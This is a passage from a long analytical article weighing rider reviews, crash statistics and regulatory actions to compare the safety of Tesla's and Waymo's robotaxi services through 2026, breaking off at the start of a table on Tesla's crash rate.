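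Lee also could not tell whether remote staff were sometimes driving the cars. A Tesla employee's photo from launch day seemed to show a desk with a steering wheel, and a Tesla job advertisement described remote operators performing "complex and intricate tasks". If staff were steering the cars through difficult spots, the videos were much less impressive. Lee, an experienced reporter, also mistook the car in one video for a robotaxi after watching the footage closely. He later removed the video from his list because it showed a Tesla in New York running the driver-assistance software sold to car owners.

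Lee predicted that Tesla would expand area by area, as Waymo had, and would not be able to do so quickly. He was right about the following year. Musk forecast eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, and Tesla fell far short. Electrek reported that when Tesla offered rides without a monitor in early 2026, it kept them to a small corridor along South Congress Avenue and Lamar Street. By autumn 2026, Tesla had grown from a dozen cars to more than 200 driverless ones, and Waymo from about 1,500 cars to more than 4,000.

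Others drew harsher conclusions from the same launch. In *'Elon is gambling'*, Hetzner (2025) reported that Elias Martinez, who hosts a site that tracks Tesla's software, thought events in the first month explained why the service had not grown, including a near-accident in which a car drove towards an oncoming train. Martinez was right about the slow start, but the headline's further suggestion that the service "cannot scale" looks wrong now that Tesla carries passengers without monitors in several cities.

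Another sceptic, who wrote AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*, had bet against the Austin launch happening at all. By January 2026 the sceptic thought it increasingly likely that the launch had been a controlled demonstration, but promised to admit being "super wrong" if Tesla achieved Level 4 driving with cameras alone by summer 2026. Tesla's driverless rides in Texas and Florida that July suggest that it met that condition, unless remote staff were doing much of the driving.

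Tesla staff may still sometimes drive the cars remotely. In August 2026 Electrek relayed a rider's claim that Tesla's support staff had "manually" driven the car to its destination. The claim is weak evidence because a passenger can hear what support staff say but can't see who is steering. It also doesn't show how often this happens.

Lee's caution about safety also held up. Fortune (2026) put Tesla's Austin record at 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or about one in 57,000 miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Lee's 16 hours of footage would cover about 320 miles. At that crash rate, a car would have roughly a 1 in 180 chance of crashing over that distance. The scrape in the car park was the only contact he saw, and it may have been too slight to count as a crash in the official figures. The official report of one crash in July 2025 was also misleading that summer.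 According to Futurism, Tesla first reported only property damage, then changed the report in December to show that someone had gone to hospital.

### The Cybercab in autumn 2026

The first prominent comparison of the Cybercab with Waymo came from Whole Mars Catalog, a well-known pro-Tesla account on X. Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, reported it in *Tesla Cybercab vs. Waymo in Austin* (2026). The account's owner took Cybercabs over the launch weekend and switched to Waymo when Tesla's service closed at 10 pm. He found the Cybercab much smoother, more confident and more natural, and said the gap was not marginal.

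The comparison rested on less riding than "a weekend" suggests. The post went up at about 11.40 pm Austin time on the Saturday, little more than a day after paid rides had opened to the public. Basenor gives no number of rides for Tesla and mentions "a late-night comparison ride" with Waymo, so the account's owner may have taken only one Waymo trip. He did concede that Austin suited Tesla, which has plenty of training data there as well as favourable roads and weather. He may well have been right about which ride was smoother, since a passenger can judge that in an evening.

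About a week later, a user of Reddit's Austin forum posted "My Cybercab held me hostage for an hour", the complaint about a ten-minute trip that took 70. The title was a joke, since passengers can end a ride whenever they like. The user had booked a ride between a supermarket and the Domain, a shopping district, both in north Austin. Lambert reported other riders' explanation. Tesla's cars avoided highways and, according to those riders, also avoided level railway crossings, so the car had to follow a railway line south until it could cross by a bridge in East Austin. The fare was $20, about the market rate. When the user booked, Tesla's app had shown the price but no estimate of the trip time.

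This is a solid complaint about service, but it may count in the car's favour on safety. Avoiding railway crossings looks like a sensible precaution after the near-accident with the train in 2025, whatever Tesla's reason was.

By November the reviewers were further apart. Lowe, who had flown to Austin to try the Cybercab, thought Waymo might not last much longer. He also called the Cybercab the first "Level 5" vehicle open to the public. Level 5 means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could, but the Cybercab was carrying passengers in only one city. He probably made the mistake because the car has no steering wheel, but removing the controls does not expand where the software can drive. Good rides in Austin, however many, could not show that the car would manage in other conditions, such as a Boston winter.

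Jeremy Clarkson wrote in the *Sunday Times* that he had booked two rides. The first car stopped around the corner from him and stayed there while its onboard assistant said it was moving. *Jeremy Clarkson tries out the Tesla Cybercab in Texas* (Renesis, 2026) adds that a Tesla operator told him through the car's loudspeaker to book another. The second car drove normally at first but then, by Clarkson's account, ran several red lights, braked for obstacles that were not there and struggled when a self-driving shopping cart crossed its path. At the destination, it announced that it was looking for a safe place to pull over and kept going, passing several places that, according to Potter, Clarkson considered perfectly good. He was worried for about ten minutes and decided that he would not use a Cybercab in London.

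Readers could have guessed Clarkson's verdict on the Cybercab before his ride, because he exaggerates as part of his job and had a history with both Tesla and self-driving cars. Tesla once sued the BBC, unsuccessfully, over his television review of its first car. In 2017 The Independent reported his complaint that a car with some self-driving ability had made two mistakes in 50 miles of motorway and could have killed him.

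His hostility does not mean his account of the red lights is false. None of the eight mistakes on Lee's list involved running a red light, so running several on one trip would be a remarkable failure. Tesla's cameras presumably recorded the junctions, and the company could settle the matter by publishing the video. His claim that the car would not stop is easier to believe, because other passengers have said Tesla's cars had trouble finding somewhere to pull over.

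### How one service gets opposite reviews

Small samples alone can explain reviews as different as Lowe's and Clarkson's. If one ride in ten goes noticeably wrong, someone who takes two rides has an 81% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If ten such people wrote honest reviews, about eight would praise the service and two would warn readers off it.

People still draw confident conclusions from samples of this size. On 3 September 2026, the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt took four rides in driverless Model Ys without an incident. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi vs. Uber* (2026) called this "the data point that matters most right now". A car with a 50% chance of an incident on each ride would complete four rides without one about 6% of the time (1 in 16).

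Who gets to ride also affects what riders conclude. Tesla picked its first passengers in 2025 and opened the Cybercab with another closed event. Smith (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab Is Now Taking Paying Customers In Austin* that the guests praised the driving. Tesla became less selective the next day, when its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that "anyone can take rides" (quoted in Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin*, 2026). Even then, people already keen on Tesla probably hurried to try it, while those who distrusted it stayed away.

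Fans are more useful witnesses than this suggests if they film the whole trip. All eight mistakes that Lee counted came from videos that Tesla fans had posted. The bigger worry is that viewers can't count rides that someone filmed but never posted.

Clips that spread because they are dramatic have the opposite bias, and they can embarrass either company. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes photographs of a Waymo that had turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported in *Woman and friends trapped in driverless car, TikTok video shows. Waymo responds* that Becky Levin Navarro said in a popular TikTok video in April 2025 that a Waymo had trapped her and her friends near an Austin expressway, and that Waymo disputed her account. Her story is much like the Cybercab "hostage" post,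 except that it involves a Waymo and is less of a joke.

Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week by August 2026. If one ride in 10,000 produced an alarming video, there would be 50 a week, which could convince people who follow the subject online that the cars fail constantly. Electrek argued that Waymo gives all those rides without the steady stream of missed-pickup videos seen with Tesla. This comparison is better than counting videos alone because it accounts for the number of rides. But it assumes that passengers of both companies are equally likely to film, and Tesla's early passengers included people who film for a living.

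Official complaint logs have a similar weakness. The Austin Chronicle reported that the city had received 108 reports of incidents with autonomous vehicles in about two years, 26 of them between March and May 2025. Waymo began carrying passengers there through Uber that March, so one would expect a cluster of reports even if the cars had not changed. The reports include a Waymo that overtook a funeral procession and a driverless car that blocked a driveway for an hour. They show which problems occur, but without mileage no one can tell whether those problems are getting more common.

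Finally, two reviewers may have tried different products. According to Smith, passengers in Austin could not request a Cybercab, so anyone hoping to compare it with a Model Y had to take whichever car came. The software also changes. In May 2026, AGI Friday (2026) viewed the software in customer-owned Teslas favourably, but only in cars with the hardware introduced in 2023 and version 14 or later of the software, using the slowest driving mode in daylight and good weather. A reviewer with an older car could have reached the opposite verdict in the same week.

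### What passengers can judge

By contrast, every ride provides a measurement of waiting time, route, comfort and drop-off, so a few dozen rides are enough to describe these aspects of a service quite well. If a service drops people off badly on one ride in ten, someone who takes 20 rides has an 88% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

The best example is the Sherwood News article by Rani Molla, who took dozens of rides with Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox around San Francisco in spring 2026. She rode by day and night, in rain and on highways. The table combines her experience, the fleet sizes she reported, and prices from Obi, an app that compares ride services.

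| San Francisco Bay Area, spring 2026 | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Yes | No |
| Cars | About 500 | More than 1,000 |
| Area covered | About twice Waymo's | San Francisco to San Jose |
| Waiting time | Often more than 20 minutes | Rarely more than 5 to 10 minutes |
| Average price | $4.30 a mile | More than twice Tesla's |
| Highways | Yes | For some customers only |

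A customer in a hurry was better off trying Waymo, unless the trip was long. When Molla wanted to travel about 55 miles to San Jose, Waymo's app estimated more than three hours because she did not yet have access to highway rides, so she took a Tesla. In Austin a few months later, the lack of highway rides was a problem for a Tesla passenger instead. Customers can use a review of routing without any statistics, but it is reliable only for that day, that city and that customer's account.

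Pickups and drop-offs have caused trouble at Waymo, Zoox and Tesla. A Waymo let Molla out in front of a busy parking garage, which infuriated a driver trying to leave. A Zoox circled the block because it could not find an acceptable place to stop, then parked in the spot it had passed up. MediaPost's *Never Mind Peace, Give Waymo A Chance* (2026) describes a Waymo that drove away before its passengers had worked out that it was waiting inside a parking lot. Fortune (2025) reported that two influencers at Tesla's 2025 launch had to go looking for their car on foot.

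An Associated Press reporter had similar experiences with Cruise, described in The Star's *No one is driving this taxi. What possibly could go wrong?* (2023). One car left him several blocks from his destination late in the evening. Cruise's chief executive apologised and said that the company had fixed the problem. On a later trip, the car took him to the right place but stopped at a bus stop just as a bus was trying to pull in.

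Fans and critics of four companies have given consistent reports over four years, which is good evidence that stopping at the kerb is a hard problem for robotaxis. This has some bearing on safety too, since a bad stop can leave a passenger walking in traffic, as happened to Brooks. We can't tell from the reports how many people have been hurt that way.

Price and convenience are even easier to judge from a ride. For The Road to Autonomy's *Field Report*, a rider took a Waymo from San Francisco's airport to Mountain View for $89.92, when the cheapest Uber cost about $60. The car was waiting when the rider arrived, and the writer thought the ride was worth the extra $30. One trip is enough to support that judgement, at least for people with similar tastes.

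### Whether riding changes people's trust

Riders seem to like robotaxis. Molla cites a national survey by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report in which 4% of consumers had ridden in one and would do so again, 1% had ridden in one and would not, and 53% said they would never ride in one. In a separate survey of places where Waymo operates, 20% had tried a robotaxi, and 90% of those were willing to ride again.

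These figures can't show whether a ride makes people trust driverless cars more, because people who distrust the cars mostly don't get into them. The riders were probably more trusting to begin with. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after a ride to measure its effect. Ideally they would also offer rides to people chosen at random, so that changes in the news or in public opinion affected people with and without a ride equally.

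Individual stories suggest a first ride can change minds. Molla described herself as a former robotaxi hater and felt surprisingly safe. A columnist in The Spectator Australia wrote that after a Waymo ride he suddenly noticed how much worse almost every human driver was. Levin Navarro's ride had the opposite effect. She gave Waymo one star and was not sure she would get into another soon. Clarkson does not seem to have changed his mind between 2017 and 2026.

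Even when a ride increases trust, the passenger may not have learned much about safety. Josie-Dee Li, a San Francisco resident who uses Waymo, Tesla and Zoox for much of her travel, told Molla she was completely sure the cars were safer than human drivers. A person might miss a red light and hit her, she said, but "a Waymo or whatever AV would never do that". No passenger's experience can support "never", though she may be right that the cars are safer on average. About six months later, Clarkson reported that a car ran several red lights on one trip.

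The public may also hold robotaxis to a higher standard than human drivers, according to evidence reported by Fortune (2026), so a company could match human safety and still fail to win people's trust. That makes the industry sensitive to a single terrible crash, as Cruise discovered. Harry Campbell, who runs a publication about driverless cars, told Molla that the industry was "a little past the stage" where one bad incident could kill a company. Waymo and Tesla have far more satisfied customers than Cruise ever had, and those customers may be more forgiving, but neither company has yet been tested as Cruise was.

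## Waymo's crash record over millions of miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Kind of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
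|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer | 63% to 92% |

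The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts, using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, and treat the human rate as exact. A fleet with three serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, and 8.8 would still be 85% below the human figure.

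The top row may also undercount serious-injury crashes, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get one in time. Two additional serious-injury crashes would cut the reduction from 95% to 91%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

Waymo's advantage has been smaller for minor crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, cites an early study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its page on the most severe outcomes, which matter most but also include those where Waymo does best.

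### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it files under the federal crash reporting order. No comparable record exists for human drivers, so its researchers estimate the human crash rate from police crash records and official traffic estimates. They include only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and exclude freeways. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, to avoid understating the human rate.

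The next adjustment is for location within a city. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs. If Waymo drives half its miles in each, the right benchmark is four crashes per million miles, even if most human driving is suburban. Waymo's researchers do this calculation for small areas across each city. They can't adjust for time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the comparison probably makes Waymo look worse than it should.

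NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. This adjustment helps Waymo the most, but without it Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The researchers make no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

Waymo's crash counts and the human figures both include crashes regardless of fault. To match police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars swerved into each other, Waymo would not count that crash. The human figures also leave out drivers who cause crashes without contact, but nobody knows whether robotaxis cause more of these crashes than human drivers do.

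Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied this approach to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Several of them work for Waymo, and the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. They sorted the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The latest data show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with 404 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes with injuries, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

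### An outside check, step by step

The best check on these figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) accounts for unreported crashes by removing Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than adding missing crashes to the human total.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, crashes on private property, crashes with a human driving and events that were not crashes, they had 736 left from all companies, including 372 involving Waymo's driverless cars. They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 64 of the 372 Waymo crashes.

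The rest is arithmetic:

- Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million.
- Human drivers had 901,525 in 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, or 4.06 per million.
- Dividing 1.28 by 4.06 gives 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.
- The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.25 to 0.40, which means a reduction of between 60% and 75%.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate.

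The researchers may have been too lenient in judging which crashes were too minor to report. However, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, more than three times as many as they found. They also looked for signs of police involvement in the crashes they had judged too minor to report, and found them in 16%. Adding 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would bring its total to about 113, still 44% below the human rate.

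Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles in Austin, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate, which is too few to show a difference in either direction. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

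The gap between Waymo's results and the IIHS team's is harder to explain in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of it comes from crash severity, since the IIHS team's figures for injury crashes alone put Waymo 76% below the human rate, though based on only five crashes. The human benchmarks also differ. The IIHS team found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles across a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, after correcting for unreported crashes and giving more weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

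Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56). Its reduction compared with human drivers looks larger in San Francisco mainly because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high as in Phoenix. The evidence that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers is strong, but the exact percentage depends on which human drivers it is compared with.

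### How much depends on Waymo

The IIHS study was not wholly independent of Waymo. It used Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody could do the same calculation for them.

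Waymo had 183 injury crashes against an expected 1,024, so the result would reverse only if Waymo were claiming more than five times the miles it drove. The size of the fleet allows a rough check. The insurance paper gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the cars covered at least 90 million miles in the next six months. Waymo had 4,488 cars in November. Even if it had already had that many in January, each would have averaged more than 110 miles a day, which is plausible for a taxi.

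*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding one kind, it should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The results support Kusano and colleagues' findings on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the method can't show whether driverless cars crash less overall.

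Insurance claims are another way to compare Waymo with human drivers, and they don't depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles, using liability claims from other people. The study found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study doesn't count every crash, since a liability claim normally alleges that the insured car was at fault. It also isn't independent, because Waymo took part, but it does show that the company's advantage doesn't come simply from having newer cars.

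A tougher objection, made in a Streetsblog USA (2026) headline, is that the average human driver is too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The existing figures show what happens when a Waymo replaces a typical driver, but they don't show that it drives better than a careful one.

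Waymo's injury figures are also lower because some of its cars are empty and have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, and most of those damaged only property. But airbags open whether or not a Waymo has passengers, and airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction as injuries, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

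The total also covers both older and newer software. Waymo's page includes an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these from the latest totals leaves 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The mix of cities also changed, so better software may not explain the whole drop, but there is no sign that the cars became more dangerous as the fleet grew.

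### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 times per 50 million miles. Waymo's early record showed no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

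At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Leaving aside cases with missing police reports, Waymo had at most three, because its three serious crashes include any fatal ones. That is encouraging, but a fleet that matched human drivers would have three or fewer by chance about 15% of the time. The much stronger evidence on serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but it doesn't show how much lower.

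A crash in Dallas on 7 August 2026 shows why small death counts need careful reading. According to the police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, a man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when a human driver hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. Both vehicles stopped, and he died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) adds that the Waymo was empty and had slowed down.

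This crash happened too late for Waymo's latest figures, which don't cover Dallas anyway. If Waymo adds the city, the crash will be counted the same way as one that its software caused. That is right for a comparison that ignores fault, but with only three serious crashes on record, each new one makes a large difference.

The crash also began much like the one that ended Cruise's service in 2023, but according to the police account, the Waymo stayed where it was instead of dragging the victim. That was the most important difference between the two crashes, but a crash rate would not show it, since each counts as one crash.

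### Freeways

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Its cars had driven few freeway miles when it designed the comparison, and they have since had repeated trouble on freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen cases in which cars drove into closed work zones. Some had passed ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year.

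On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. California's DMV banned Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency complained of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three months earlier, another California regulator had cleared Waymo to operate on every kind of road.

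Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice at the end of November, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Waymo pointed out that nobody had crashed or been hurt on Highway 101, but a car that enters a work zone at speed endangers the workers even if it misses them. In earlier disputes, Waymo also cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes. That figure covers surface streets, so it can't be used to rebut a complaint about freeways.

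The three cars at Burlingame also show how a robotaxi fleet differs from the same number of human drivers. When one human driver misreads a closure, the next is no more likely to misread it, except perhaps by following the first. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be a fault in all of them. A low average crash rate from ordinary days can therefore hide a situation that the whole fleet handles badly. The usual confidence intervals don't account for this because they treat crashes as independent.

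### Floods, new cities and trouble without a crash

A week after the freeway ban, Waymo's cars had the same problem on flooded roads. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, so Waymo suspended service in the city.

Suspending the service was sensible, but it removes some of the most difficult miles from Waymo's record, while the human benchmark still includes people who drove through the storm. The effect on the totals so far is probably small, because only 5% of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. It could matter more when Waymo moves into cities with long winters, since none of the five places in its figures gets much snow.

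Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas by November, but the crash data cover five. Teoh and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to new locations. The results from Atlanta, a recent addition, are somewhat reassuring. Waymo had about 7 injury crashes there in 8.6 million miles, compared with 56 expected from human drivers. But the Atlanta data can't show how the cars would handle snow, and the surface-street data from all five areas showed no sign of the freeway problems.

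Some failures don't cause crashes. In Dallas, an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews on their way to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, and a deputy constable had to get in and drive it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, any harm to the patient won't appear in crash statistics.

In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, so the crash counts toward Waymo's injury total. In Austin that same month, a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop arms out after a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car. The car hit nobody, so the incident doesn't affect Waymo's crash rate. The NTSB, the federal agency investigating both cases, notes that Austin's school district has reported several other Waymos passing stopped buses.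 Six vehicles passed the bus that day, so human drivers were doing it too. Nobody has counted how often Waymos or human drivers do this per mile, so there is no human benchmark for this worrying behavior.

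## Tesla's crash record in Austin and beyond

By the end of September 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about two million miles with no safety monitor aboard, less than 1% of the distance Waymo's cars had covered by June. Tesla must report its crashes to NHTSA, but it chooses when to announce its mileage and how to break it down. Dividing crashes by miles gives a rough crash rate, but the result and how it compares with human driving vary greatly depending on which crashes, miles and human drivers are included.

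### What is in the federal files

The fullest count is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post by a critic of Tesla. It is based on federal data and covers July 2025 to September 2026.

| | Monitor aboard | No monitor aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 19 | 24 |
| Crashes with an injury | 2 | At least 1 |
| Crashes that sent someone to hospital | 1 | 1 |
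| Miles | About 800,000 by mid-January 2026 | Nearly 2 million by the end of September |

The total of 43 fits the trend in earlier counts. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counted 36 reports in the September data release, up from 22 in July. The split between the columns is less certain because the right-hand column may include some crashes from Tesla's tests of Cybercabs with a human supervising.

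Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* contains Tesla's own descriptions of the first 17 crashes, through March 2026. All 17 involved a Model Y in Austin with a monitor aboard. In eight, someone else ran into the Tesla, usually from behind while it was waiting at a light or a stop sign. In one, a dog ran into the car. In six, the car hit something stationary while the software was driving, including a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole and a parked tow truck. In the remaining two, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely.

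Most of the 17 crashes were minor, and 15 injured nobody. The only one that sent someone to hospital happened when an SUV rear-ended a Tesla moving forward at 2 mph. But in eight of the 17, a Tesla controlled by the company's software or staff hit something, so other drivers' carelessness explains only about half of the crashes.

One of the software's mistakes has also recurred. In September 2025 a car turned into a parking lot in Austin and drove into a chain across the entrance. Eight months later another car did the same in Dallas, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) describes a car that drove through bollards in August. Hitting a chain at 5 mph does little harm, but critics of camera-only cars would expect them to have trouble with thin objects.

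### A rate for the driverless cars

Tesla announced 380,000 unsupervised miles on 22 July 2026, and one million around the Cybercab launch in early September. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results, gives the latest cumulative total, nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about two million miles) by the end of September. The total is now well above two million miles, since Tesla reported more than 400,000 in Austin alone for one week in October. But the crash count stops in September, so the mileage used with it has to stop there too.

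Twenty-four crashes in two million miles is a rate of 12 per million miles, or one every 83,000 miles. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval runs from 7.7 to 17.9 per million miles, or from one every 130,000 miles to one every 56,000. The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the mileage or in the classification of crashes.

Dividing all 43 crashes by the two million driverless miles gives a meaningless rate of one every 47,000 miles, because 19 of the crashes happened on miles driven with a monitor. Tesla has published no total for those miles after January, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for the whole service.

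The crash count and the mileage also have to cover the same period. In autumn 2025, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven 250,000 miles, and Electrek, a site known for harsh coverage of Tesla, calculated a rate of one crash every 62,500 miles, which implies four crashes. The descriptions that Tesla later released show seven crashes by the end of September 2025. Several hadn't yet appeared in the public data, so Electrek probably understated the crash rate, which was likely closer to one every 36,000 miles.

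Tesla's totals suggest that its driverless cars have been crashing less often per mile, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles. The driverless cars had nine crashes up to the end of July, nine in August and six in September, or about 18 in the first million miles and six in the second. If the risk per mile had stayed the same, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. But three late reports for September would be enough to make the difference look like chance, so this is only a hopeful sign.

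There is no clear sign that Tesla's cars crashed more after the monitors left. The monitored cars had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles, compared with 12 per million for the driverless cars. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the software and streets changed between the two periods, but the figures don't support the expectation that crashes would multiply without monitors.

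### The "four times worse" estimate

In February 2026 Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing about four times as often as human drivers. Fortune repeated the estimate, and a second Fortune article, Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, gives the inputs:

- Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin since the launch.
- The cars had driven about 700,000 paid miles through November, which Electrek extended to 800,000 by mid-January.
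- Tesla's safety report gave one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average American driver.

The average driver would therefore have about 3.5 collisions over 800,000 miles, and Tesla's 14 is four times that. Gioino also used a federal figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, which gives 1.6 expected crashes. That makes Tesla look almost nine times worse, though she rounded this to eight.

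The division is right, but the crashes are not alike. In seven of the 14, the Tesla was moving at 2 mph or less. In one, a pedicab clipped a mirror at a red light, and in another, a tyre touched the corner of a curb while the car reversed into a parking space. Tesla's figure for human drivers probably doesn't include all scrapes this small.

Electrek's mileage figure is also unreliable because it covered only paid miles, while at least two of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If, hypothetically, the cars drove one unpaid mile for every two paid ones, they would have covered 1.2 million miles in total, and the "four times" figure would fall to 2.7.

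The 800,000-mile figure may also have been too high. Tesla reported a total of 250,000 miles in autumn 2025 and about 700,000 by the end of November. The fleet would have had to drive 450,000 miles in about six weeks after taking four months to drive the first 250,000. The later total may have included paid trips in the Bay Area, where humans were driving. If so, the Austin cars had driven far fewer than 800,000 miles and were crashing more often than Electrek estimated.

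The monitors also complicate the comparison because, as Electrek rightly stressed, the software alone would presumably have crashed more often. But that doesn't fix the problem of comparing incidents as minor as a scraped mirror with crashes reported to police.

The estimate is also uncertain because there were so few crashes. Even if every input were correct, the 95% interval would run from about two to nearly seven times the human rate. The estimate was a fair reason to ask Tesla for more data in February 2026, but it didn't measure how dangerous the cars were. People who still quote it in late 2026 are describing an older service that had someone aboard to stop the car.

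### How the answer changes

The table below shows the early record and the driverless one under different choices. The insurance institute used the urban figure of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles to check Waymo.

| Tesla's record | Human comparison | Tesla's rate as a multiple of the human rate | 95% interval |
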